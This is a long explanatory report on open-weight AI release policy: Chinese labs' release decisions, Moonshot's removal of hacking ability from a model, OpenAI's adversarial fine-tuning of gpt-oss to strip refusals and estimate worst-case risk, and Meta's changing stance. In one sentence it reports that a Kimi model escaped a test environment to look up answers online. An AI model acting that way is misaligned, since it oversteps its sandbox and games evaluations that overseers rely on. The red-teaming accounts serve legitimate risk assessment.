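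An example with invented numbers shows how the same evidence can push people in opposite directions. Suppose the risk from openness is the chance that dangerous AI arrives within 20 years, multiplied by the chance that publishing it then causes a catastrophe. In 2015, one person puts these chances at 2% and 50%, which gives a risk of 1%. Another puts them at 50% and 90%, which gives 45%. If evidence from the next decade persuades both that the right figures are 50% and 10%, they will agree on a risk of 5%, which is five times the first person's original estimate and a ninth of the second's.

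Bengio and Alexander changed their positions in different directions, but their views are closer than that suggests. In 2024, Bengio thought that releasing the models of the time might do more good than harm. Alexander does not expect open weights to remain tolerable as models improve. They disagree mainly about whether governments should act against misuse before or after the first serious incident.

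LeCun saw the same progress but did not join the critics of openness. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun also thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. Yet LeCun has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, and he defended open-source AI in a speech at a United Nations event in 2026. Belshaw (2026) published the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and summarised LeCun as saying that fears about AI are overblown and probably serve to bring in regulation that would destroy open-source competitors. Someone who expects people to be able to control human-level AI can therefore accept Bengio's new estimate of when it will arrive and still reject his conclusion about publishing it.

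## Chinese laboratories that opened and closed

Bengio and Alexander reconsidered how dangerous publishing weights might be, but several Chinese companies changed their release policies in 2025 because a competitor had published a strong model and become famous for it. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, reversed its position within weeks. Moonshot AI, a start-up, took about six months. Alibaba, which had been publishing models since 2023, continued to keep its largest ones closed.

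### DeepSeek's R1 and Baidu's reversal

DeepSeek, a laboratory financed by a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before answering, and it did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, the leading closed model of that kind. DeepSeek's licence let anyone use the weights commercially or distil them into smaller models.

People outside China quickly adopted DeepSeek's R1. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face. Among models created in the year to August 2025, R1 was the most downloaded, with 2.8% of the total. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American ones for 15.8%, although American companies had dominated the site a few years earlier. Volunteers and online groups had larger shares than either country, partly because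 they repackage other developers' models.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had spent much of 2024 arguing against open models. He said that closed models were more capable, that their developers had a way to pay for researchers and computing, and that open models would fall further behind. He also thought the comparison with open-source software was misleading, since thousands of programmers can improve a shared program, but people who download a model don't help train the next one.

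On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open Ernie 4.5, its next main model, from 30 June. A few days later, Li told investors he had learned from DeepSeek that publishing its best models helps a company win users, because people are curious and try them. Baidu published a family of Ernie 4.5 models with up to 424 billion parameters on the promised date.

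R1 was good evidence against Li's prediction that open models would fall behind, since it was an open model that had almost caught up with the best closed ones. It did not answer his question about who would pay for the training, and it was not evidence about misuse, which was not among the main reasons he gave in either year. R1 also changed what Baidu stood to gain from opening Ernie. The company's chatbot now had a free and more famous rival, and in the same week Baidu said it would stop charging for its own. Because the evidence and Baidu's interests both favoured opening Ernie, the timing cannot show how much each influenced the decision.

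Li's statements changed more than Baidu's practice. In November 2025, nine months after Li praised the effect of opening a company's best models, Baidu introduced Ernie 5.0 as a closed model.

### Alibaba's two tiers

Alibaba had less to reverse because it published the weights of some models but sold its largest, under the name Max, only through its own services. It published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, and by the spring of 2025 its open models ranged from versions small enough for a phone to one with 235 billion parameters. It launched the closed Qwen2.5-Max nine days after R1 appeared, and Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025. Bloomberg reported the launch of Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Alibaba said the new model could rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not publish its weights.

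The open models still spread widely. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for research that used language models. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Meta's Llama. Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices. The count is by family, so Qwen's share may include some use of its closed Max models.

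Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has explained that the company does not need to charge for its open models because people rent cloud computing to run them. Webster (2026) likewise suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Qwen's users may bring business to Chinese cloud services. However, a competing cloud company can also rent out a published model, without having paid to train it. Alibaba can accept losing business this way on its smaller models because they advertise its services and cost less to train. It would lose much more by publishing a flagship that customers will pay extra for, which is probably why the Max models stay closed.

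### Moonshot opens Kimi

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with Alibaba among its investors. Its chatbot, Kimi, became popular the next year because it could analyse long documents, but lost ground after DeepSeek released R1, according to *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave*. Kimi was a closed product at first. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) reports that Moonshot began releasing its models after DeepSeek had become prominent with open ones.

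Moonshot regained some of its standing in July 2025, when it published Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Tony Peng, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told The Wire China that K2 succeeded because it was cheap for what it could do and might work well as an agent. It is hard to know how much its openness helped, because a cheap closed model might also have won users, though fewer foreign programmers would have tried it.

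Moonshot has since found ways to earn money from models it gives away. It announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and put it into its own products. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes how it then published the weights, a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few users can run it themselves and most must rent access. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. This partly protects Moonshot from cloud companies that sell the same model for less.

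Moonshot also briefly delays releasing its weights. It offered K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Customers who wanted the model during those twelve days had to get it from Moonshot.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also changed what it was willing to publish. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with extensive further training, much of it reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the developers saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. They traced the improvement to security material in the general text and code used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. They removed both, kept the ordinary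 programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's results for two other models.

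| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained on its predecessor. Moonshot still published a model much better at hacking than any it had published before.

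An attacker could make up some of the difference with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, an 81% success rate within three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance of success per attempt, compared with 54.4% for the uncut version. Five attempts with the released model would then succeed 94% of the time, more often than three with the uncut one. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released model may never solve some of them. For tasks it can sometimes solve, though, the cuts mostly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs.

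The cuts may have done so little because they came late. Moonshot started from K3, which had already been trained, whereas EleutherAI and its partners filtered their models' training text from the beginning. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming. Someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it knows much of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot wanted its model to keep that skill. Anyone with enough computing power can also fine-tune the published weights on the kinds of security tasks Moonshot left out.

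The source code and the hint make the test much easier than an attack on an unfamiliar system, so the 81% does not mean that K3.1 Pro would break into four out of five programs by itself. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it did worse on another test, ExploitBench. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart examined K3 in July 2026, and it did not run code of its choosing in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 of them on average.

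Better evidence came after the release from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model tries to break into over many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, and that neither completed the hardest. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. In June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to withhold two models, including Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. By November, anyone with the hardware could run a model with similar hacking ability, even after Moonshot's cuts, and no government could switch it off.

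### Moonshot's rule for releases

Moonshot explained the cuts when it announced the model, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. In support, it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews.

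This is marginal-risk reasoning with a baseline that rises whenever a closed developer launches a stronger model. Under such a rule, Moonshot could publish a model of any ability if it waited for its competitors to launch one as strong. The comparison also ignores the control that closed developers keep over their customers. A criminal who would be caught using a closed model gains a lot when an equally good open one appears.

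A comparison with other open-weight models is more useful. On Moonshot's own test, the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash by nearly five points, while the released K3.1 Pro trails it by nearly five. If that test were the right measure, the uncut model would have given attackers something new, and the cuts would have removed most of it. But AISI's results suggest that K3.1 Pro did add something in longer attacks.

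Moonshot had reasons to look careful. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to find the answers online. But the company published the figure that makes its cuts look modest, and it gave up a score that would have put it ahead of DeepSeek. Maier calls the with-and-without comparison rare and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same.

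Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model also became better at exploiting them than its designers had intended. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of the weights because of this risk. The weights were public by 22 October, when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared. A delay gives defenders time to use the model first but leaves its skills intact, while Moonshot's cuts are permanent but small. Both developers changed a release because they had measured a dangerous skill. Nothing comparable preceded the decisions to open Ernie and Kimi in 2025.

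### What the Chinese government permits

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster thinks the many observers who took this as an endorsement of publishing weights read too much into one line. Xi next said that AI must remain secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

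He reasons that the government could have stopped the release of K3 and other strong models, so it must have found their risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's view, since China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

The government became more specific three months later, on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The plan, which the commerce ministry explained in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The ministry said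 that non-state groups or other malicious actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must always remain under human control.

In the same answers, the ministry said it wanted to encourage open source. A company that publishes AI technology would receive an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

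Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft covers a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. K3 and K3.1 Pro exceed the size limit. Until the final list appears, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. According to the account, DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights".

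The draft is lenient towards open weights even compared with private sales. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad counts as a technology export, the ministry said in Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026). A company that uses its own cloud abroad, where the risk is easier to control, can get an automatic licence. A company that publishes the same weights worldwide would also get one, even though it would have no control over them. The ministries evidently value the influence that open models bring, but they have also built a procedure they could tighten later.

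The draft probably did not cause Moonshot's cuts, although only a week separated the two announcements. Moonshot had to choose its training data well before it could release the model. However, the ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, so Moonshot may have known what to expect. Removing hacking material would also make it harder for an official to classify K3.1 Pro as a banned technology.

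### Why they publish

DeepSeek showed how much attention a Chinese company could win by publishing a strong model, which better explains when Baidu and Moonshot opened their models than most of the usual explanations do. Most of those describe conditions that already existed in 2024, when both companies kept their models closed: American export controls limited their supply of chips, their models were behind the best American ones, and the government spoke well of open source. These conditions help explain why opening was worthwhile.

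A shortage of chips is a plausible reason for a start-up to publish its model weights. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If other firms run the model, the start-up can keep more chips for training. Moonshot's licence for K3 suggests that the company wants a share of what those firms earn, and perhaps that it never intended only to give its work away.

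Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a blunter explanation in July 2026, saying that Chinese laboratories publish because they are behind and "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Ball's employer competes with these models, but his claim can be tested because it implies that the companies will close their models as they catch up. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro even though it scored 65.7% on one test of programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Foreign customers may distrust a Chinese API even when the model is competitive, and weights they can run on their own machines partly solve that problem.

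Download figures may overstate how well openness has worked abroad. Dunivin estimates that, among 2026 papers that used a single model family, Chinese open-weight models were the choice in 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions but only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Scientists are not typical customers, but much of their demand for these models came from within China.

Some of the companies' leaders probably also believe in openness. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024, before R1 made the company famous, that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. DeepSeek had published its main models from the start, so conviction explains its behaviour fairly well, but it explains Moonshot's less well. Yang said in March 2026 that open models were becoming the industry's standard, according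 to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), but his company had sold a closed model until it fell behind. One of Moonshot's investors says in Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* that the company publishes to earn trust, attract staff and get "independent validation no marketing budget can buy".

The companies all work under the same government policy, so policy cannot explain the differences between them, but their businesses differ. Alibaba and Baidu have large cloud divisions and many existing customers, and both have kept their newest flagship models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot have neither, and they publish their best models. Four companies are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits commercial need better than any shared belief about the danger of releasing weights.

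## OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025

At the end of January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman about releasing model weights during a question-and-answer session. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing the idea, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

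Altman did not mention risk, so his reply is not evidence that OpenAI had found open weights safer than it once thought. The safety evidence came later, from a test OpenAI ran before publishing two open-weight models in August. Its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured how dangerous it was.

### From the promise to the release

In February, Altman asked his followers on X whether they preferred a model small enough for a phone or one about as capable as o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model. DIGITIMES reports that 53.9% chose the second. On 31 March he promised to publish an open-weight model within the year. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a commercial reason in a statement Willison also quoted. He said start-ups and software developers had told OpenAI they wanted models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises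 and use without giving up control of their data.

OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June it said that an unexpected technical breakthrough needed more time, according to ActuIA. On 11 July, a few days before the new date, Altman announced a further delay for safety tests. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and that this was new for OpenAI. His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

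OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The licence allows commercial use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on the main tests of reasoning.

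### Reasons and rivals

OpenAI's announcement gave several reasons for the release. Open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed ones, and would let governments and companies run AI on their own machines. They would also help safety researchers. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had avoided training them to make this reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers could study whether it reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI also said that capable open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails", presumably meaning that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

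Altman was more direct when he spoke to reporters in San Francisco in mid-August (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). He said that if OpenAI had not released the models, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". NDTV quotes him as saying that this was not the only factor but "loomed large". Fortune (2025) also traces OpenAI's change in position to R1 and the market's reaction to it.

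In 2023 Sutskever named competition as the main reason for keeping GPT-4's design secret. By 2025 competition had become a reason to release weights, because OpenAI's rivals were giving their models away and programmers were getting used to building on them. OpenAI sells access to AI, so it has an interest in which models programmers learn to use, even if they pay nothing at first.

OpenAI also gave up much less than it would have by publishing its best model. It kept GPT-5 closed, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) reports that it launched that model two days after gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models handle only text, and the announcement directed customers who wanted images or sound to the API. This arrangement resembles Alibaba's. Altman described the release as the result of billions of dollars of research, but the final training run for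 the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $8.4 million at $4 an hour.

OpenAI's return to open weights also fits Sutskever's 2023 comments in favour of open-sourcing less capable models. The company resumed releasing the weights of some new language models but kept its policy of withholding those of its most capable ones.

### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a similar model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

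The researchers simulated this attacker in two steps. First, they used further reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another in hacking, using security puzzles. They used the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so few real attackers would have had better tools.

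They wanted to know whether either version reached the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July, but had released it with safeguards that the company controlled. An open-weight model would not have those safeguards.

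No test score corresponds exactly to High, so the researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. They removed o3's refusals for the biology tests to make the comparison fair. To estimate the marginal risk, they also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: R1-0528 (an updated R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

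### What the altered model could do

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents its biology scores in a graph. The table takes the numbers from Paper Notes' summary of the study and gives them in percent. OpenAI calculated the expert level differently for different tests, so the expert column is only a rough guide.

| Biology test | gpt-oss before alteration | gpt-oss after alteration | Best Chinese open model | o3 | Expert level |
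|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

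The altered model was no better than o3 on three of the tests and almost level with it on the first. Sources differ on the first test's result, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model beat o3 by one point, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the gap as 1.2 points.

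The models answered written questions about biological threats far better than the experts did, but were worse at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. OpenAI's reassurance therefore depends mostly on the last two rows. Even that evidence is mixed, because every model scored above the average human expert on another set of questions about troubleshooting in virology, according to the model card.

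Most of the improvement came from the cheaper parts of the attack. After the researchers removed the model's refusals and added a browser, it scored 75.4%, 66.9%, 25.6% and 24.6% on the four tests. Specialist biology training then added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. An attacker with far less money than the hypothetical one could therefore have achieved most of the improvement. But the small gains from the biology training support OpenAI's view that it had nearly reached the limit of what this kind of training could achieve.

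SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

On professional-level security puzzles, the hacking version scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be chance. Neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated break-ins to a computer network without help. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

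The study also gives one reason to doubt that limiting training data is an effective safeguard. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggested that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the biology data, although they later noted that they had not tried this.

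They concluded that gpt-oss added at most a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either subject.

### Testing the altered model

Wallace and colleagues note that when other developers published open weights, they usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. This can be misleading, as the second row of the table shows. As released, gpt-oss refused the questions about biological threats and scored zero, so it would have seemed perfectly safe on this measure. Removing its refusals, with no other change, raised the score to 62.5%.

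In 2019 the Middlebury researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda in order to study its misuse. But they did not compare the result with other models or with a level of danger that would have stopped the release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked how dangerous a skilled person could make the model by altering its weights, and used the answer in deciding whether to release it.

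It is less clear how much the answer could have changed that decision. Altman had promised the model in March, and OpenAI had aimed for something weaker than o3, which it already considered acceptable, so the model was likely to pass from the start. The test still guarded against a surprise, and the July delay suggests that OpenAI was willing to wait for safety work. But the test cannot explain why OpenAI wanted to publish weights again, because Altman had announced the plan months earlier.

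### A baseline that rises

OpenAI's second argument, that similar models were already available, became stronger during testing. According to the model card, the researchers at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking after they came out partway through. OpenAI cited both additions as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

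The new models weakened the case against release on one of the four tests, though gpt-oss itself was no less capable. On the test of practical knowledge, the altered gpt-oss was 7 points ahead of R1-0528 but only 1.1 points ahead of Kimi K2. On the long questions, R1-0528 was already slightly ahead. On the two tests of laboratory procedures, neither new model beat R1-0528, so the comparison did not change.

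The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible. The researchers did not alter the Chinese models or give them a browser in these tests, so an attacker could presumably have got more out of them too. Without a browser or hostile training, gpt-oss scored 68.0% on practical knowledge and R1-0528 scored 68.7%. On the test with unpublished procedures, however, gpt-oss was 4.6 points ahead of the best Chinese model even before alteration, a lead that Wallace and colleagues found was too large to be chance.

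A lead of that size may be harmless once, but such leads can add up. If each later open model improved on its predecessor by the same 4.6 points, and hostile training added as much as it did to gpt-oss, the score after that training would rise from 25.7% to 39.5% in three more releases, passing the expert level of 36.4%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly better than what was already public.

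Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI based its decision on "a moving target". They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Those companies could now use gpt-oss as their baseline. They also note that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss without safeguards soon appeared, although OpenAI had assumed this would happen and tested for it.

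The objection applies to the series of releases rather than to any one of them. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong to publish gpt-oss, since withholding it would have protected few people, just as withholding GPT-2 would have protected few once the Brown students had published their copy.

Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, so that successive releases do not gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as a limit on absolute risk because it does not depend on what other companies have published, but only if OpenAI set it in advance and kept to it.

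### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It did not ask them to repeat the hostile training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and skill for experiments on this scale. The company offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline.

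The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Some of the changes strengthened the simulated attack, such as training the model on more procedures containing mistakes. OpenAI also added a troubleshooting test whose material was not on the internet, so that a model could not have memorised the answers.

METR (2025) published its own account. It had agreed to suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft of the study, but it says its conclusions did not change. Özcan and colleagues describe the decision as made "without external oversight". That is fair if oversight means the power to stop a release,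 but the outsiders did improve the test.

METR's main concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It asked OpenAI to state what results would meet that threshold, for example how many groups of experts a model would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it makes an overall judgement from test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or how it had chosen them.

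o3, the model used for comparison, was itself close to the limit. METR noted that it had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except the one with published laboratory procedures. One recommendation was to drop that test from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the others missed. Without it, o3 would have been above the expert level on every remaining test, and "no better than o3" would have been much less reassuring. The conclusion now depends less on this choice, because o3 also falls short of the experts on the new test with unpublished procedures.

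The definition of High also concerns novices, but the study measured how models answered questions, not whether novices with gpt-oss could do more in a laboratory than novices without it. Wallace and colleagues call most of their tests harmless substitutes for the skills an attacker would need. An experiment with people would measure uplift more directly, but it would be slow and expensive, and nobody could ethically let participants make a real weapon.

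The test also assumed an attacker with limited resources. METR observed that it did not cover a better-funded group, such as a biology company that retrained the model for legitimate research and published the improved weights. A criminal could then start from those weights. Training methods will also improve after 2025, while the published weights remain available. The test is therefore good evidence of what people could do with gpt-oss at the time, but weaker evidence of what they will eventually do with it.

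Zhang quotes a more general warning from the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is true of any test that depends on how hard the testers try. Still, if skilled people with a large budget attack a model and fail, that should lower one's estimate of the danger, and outsiders learn much more from it than from a list of refusals.

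### Open and closed models since gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the altered models, and it described their training only in outline to avoid instructing attackers. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from the originals to sort text according to a safety policy the user supplies. Its main products remained closed. In September 2026, two months after signing an open letter in support of open-weight models, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which customers pay to use through its API.

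In the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, one user asked for a successor to gpt-oss with 48 billion parameters, distilled from the closed GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not rely on its 2025 results to justify such a release. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if AI kept improving at the same rate, even small open models might reach High capability. Developers would then need new ways to stop people from retraining models for harm, and society would need better defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

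## Meta's changes of course, 2023 to 2026

Meta became the best-known American supporter of open weights with its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version, but not those of its strongest model, Muse Wonder. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls the company, defended his policy in writing in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so readers can compare his arguments with each other and with Meta's releases.

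| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers only, until someone leaked them |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, free for most businesses |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Weights, on similar terms |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights, on similar terms |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Use in Meta's apps, and an API preview for selected partners |
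| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Use in Meta's apps and through an API for developers |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under a permissive open-source licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No weights, with a decision still to come |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Weights, with commercial limits |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No weights |

Meta does not appear to have released a Llama 5. *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page on Meta's developer site, lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models but no later Llama.

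### From a leak to a policy

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone made the weights public by posting them on an internet forum. Meta had decided to share the model only with people it approved, although Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, dates the company's embrace of open source to this release.

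Meta chose to publish Llama 2's weights that July and let most businesses use them for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. By then the leaked LLaMA weights had circulated for over four months without any known disaster, which was weak evidence of safety for the same reasons as the quiet months after GPT-2. The leak gave better evidence of the benefits, because within weeks outsiders had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and adapted it to run on laptops.

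Publishing weights also put little of Meta's revenue at risk, because the company earned its money from advertising and had no successful chatbot to protect. Nolan writes that Llama gave the company influence over other developers while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning on 23 July 2024 in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day, including a version with 405 billion parameters that it considered competitive with the best closed models. He wrote that developers wanted to adapt models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He expected Llama to become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had, and to be the most advanced model from 2025. He also wrote that Apple's control over what Meta could build on phones had hurt Meta, and that he did not want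 another company to have that power over its AI.

Zuckerberg then argued that publishing Llama would not hurt Meta. Competition was so intense that giving away one model would not give away much of a lead, and Meta did not depend on selling access to models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes him as writing that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" or Meta's ability to pay for research. On safety, he argued that more people could inspect an open model, and that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to counter criminals who had the same model. He also argued that keeping weights secret would not stop China from getting them, since spies could steal them.

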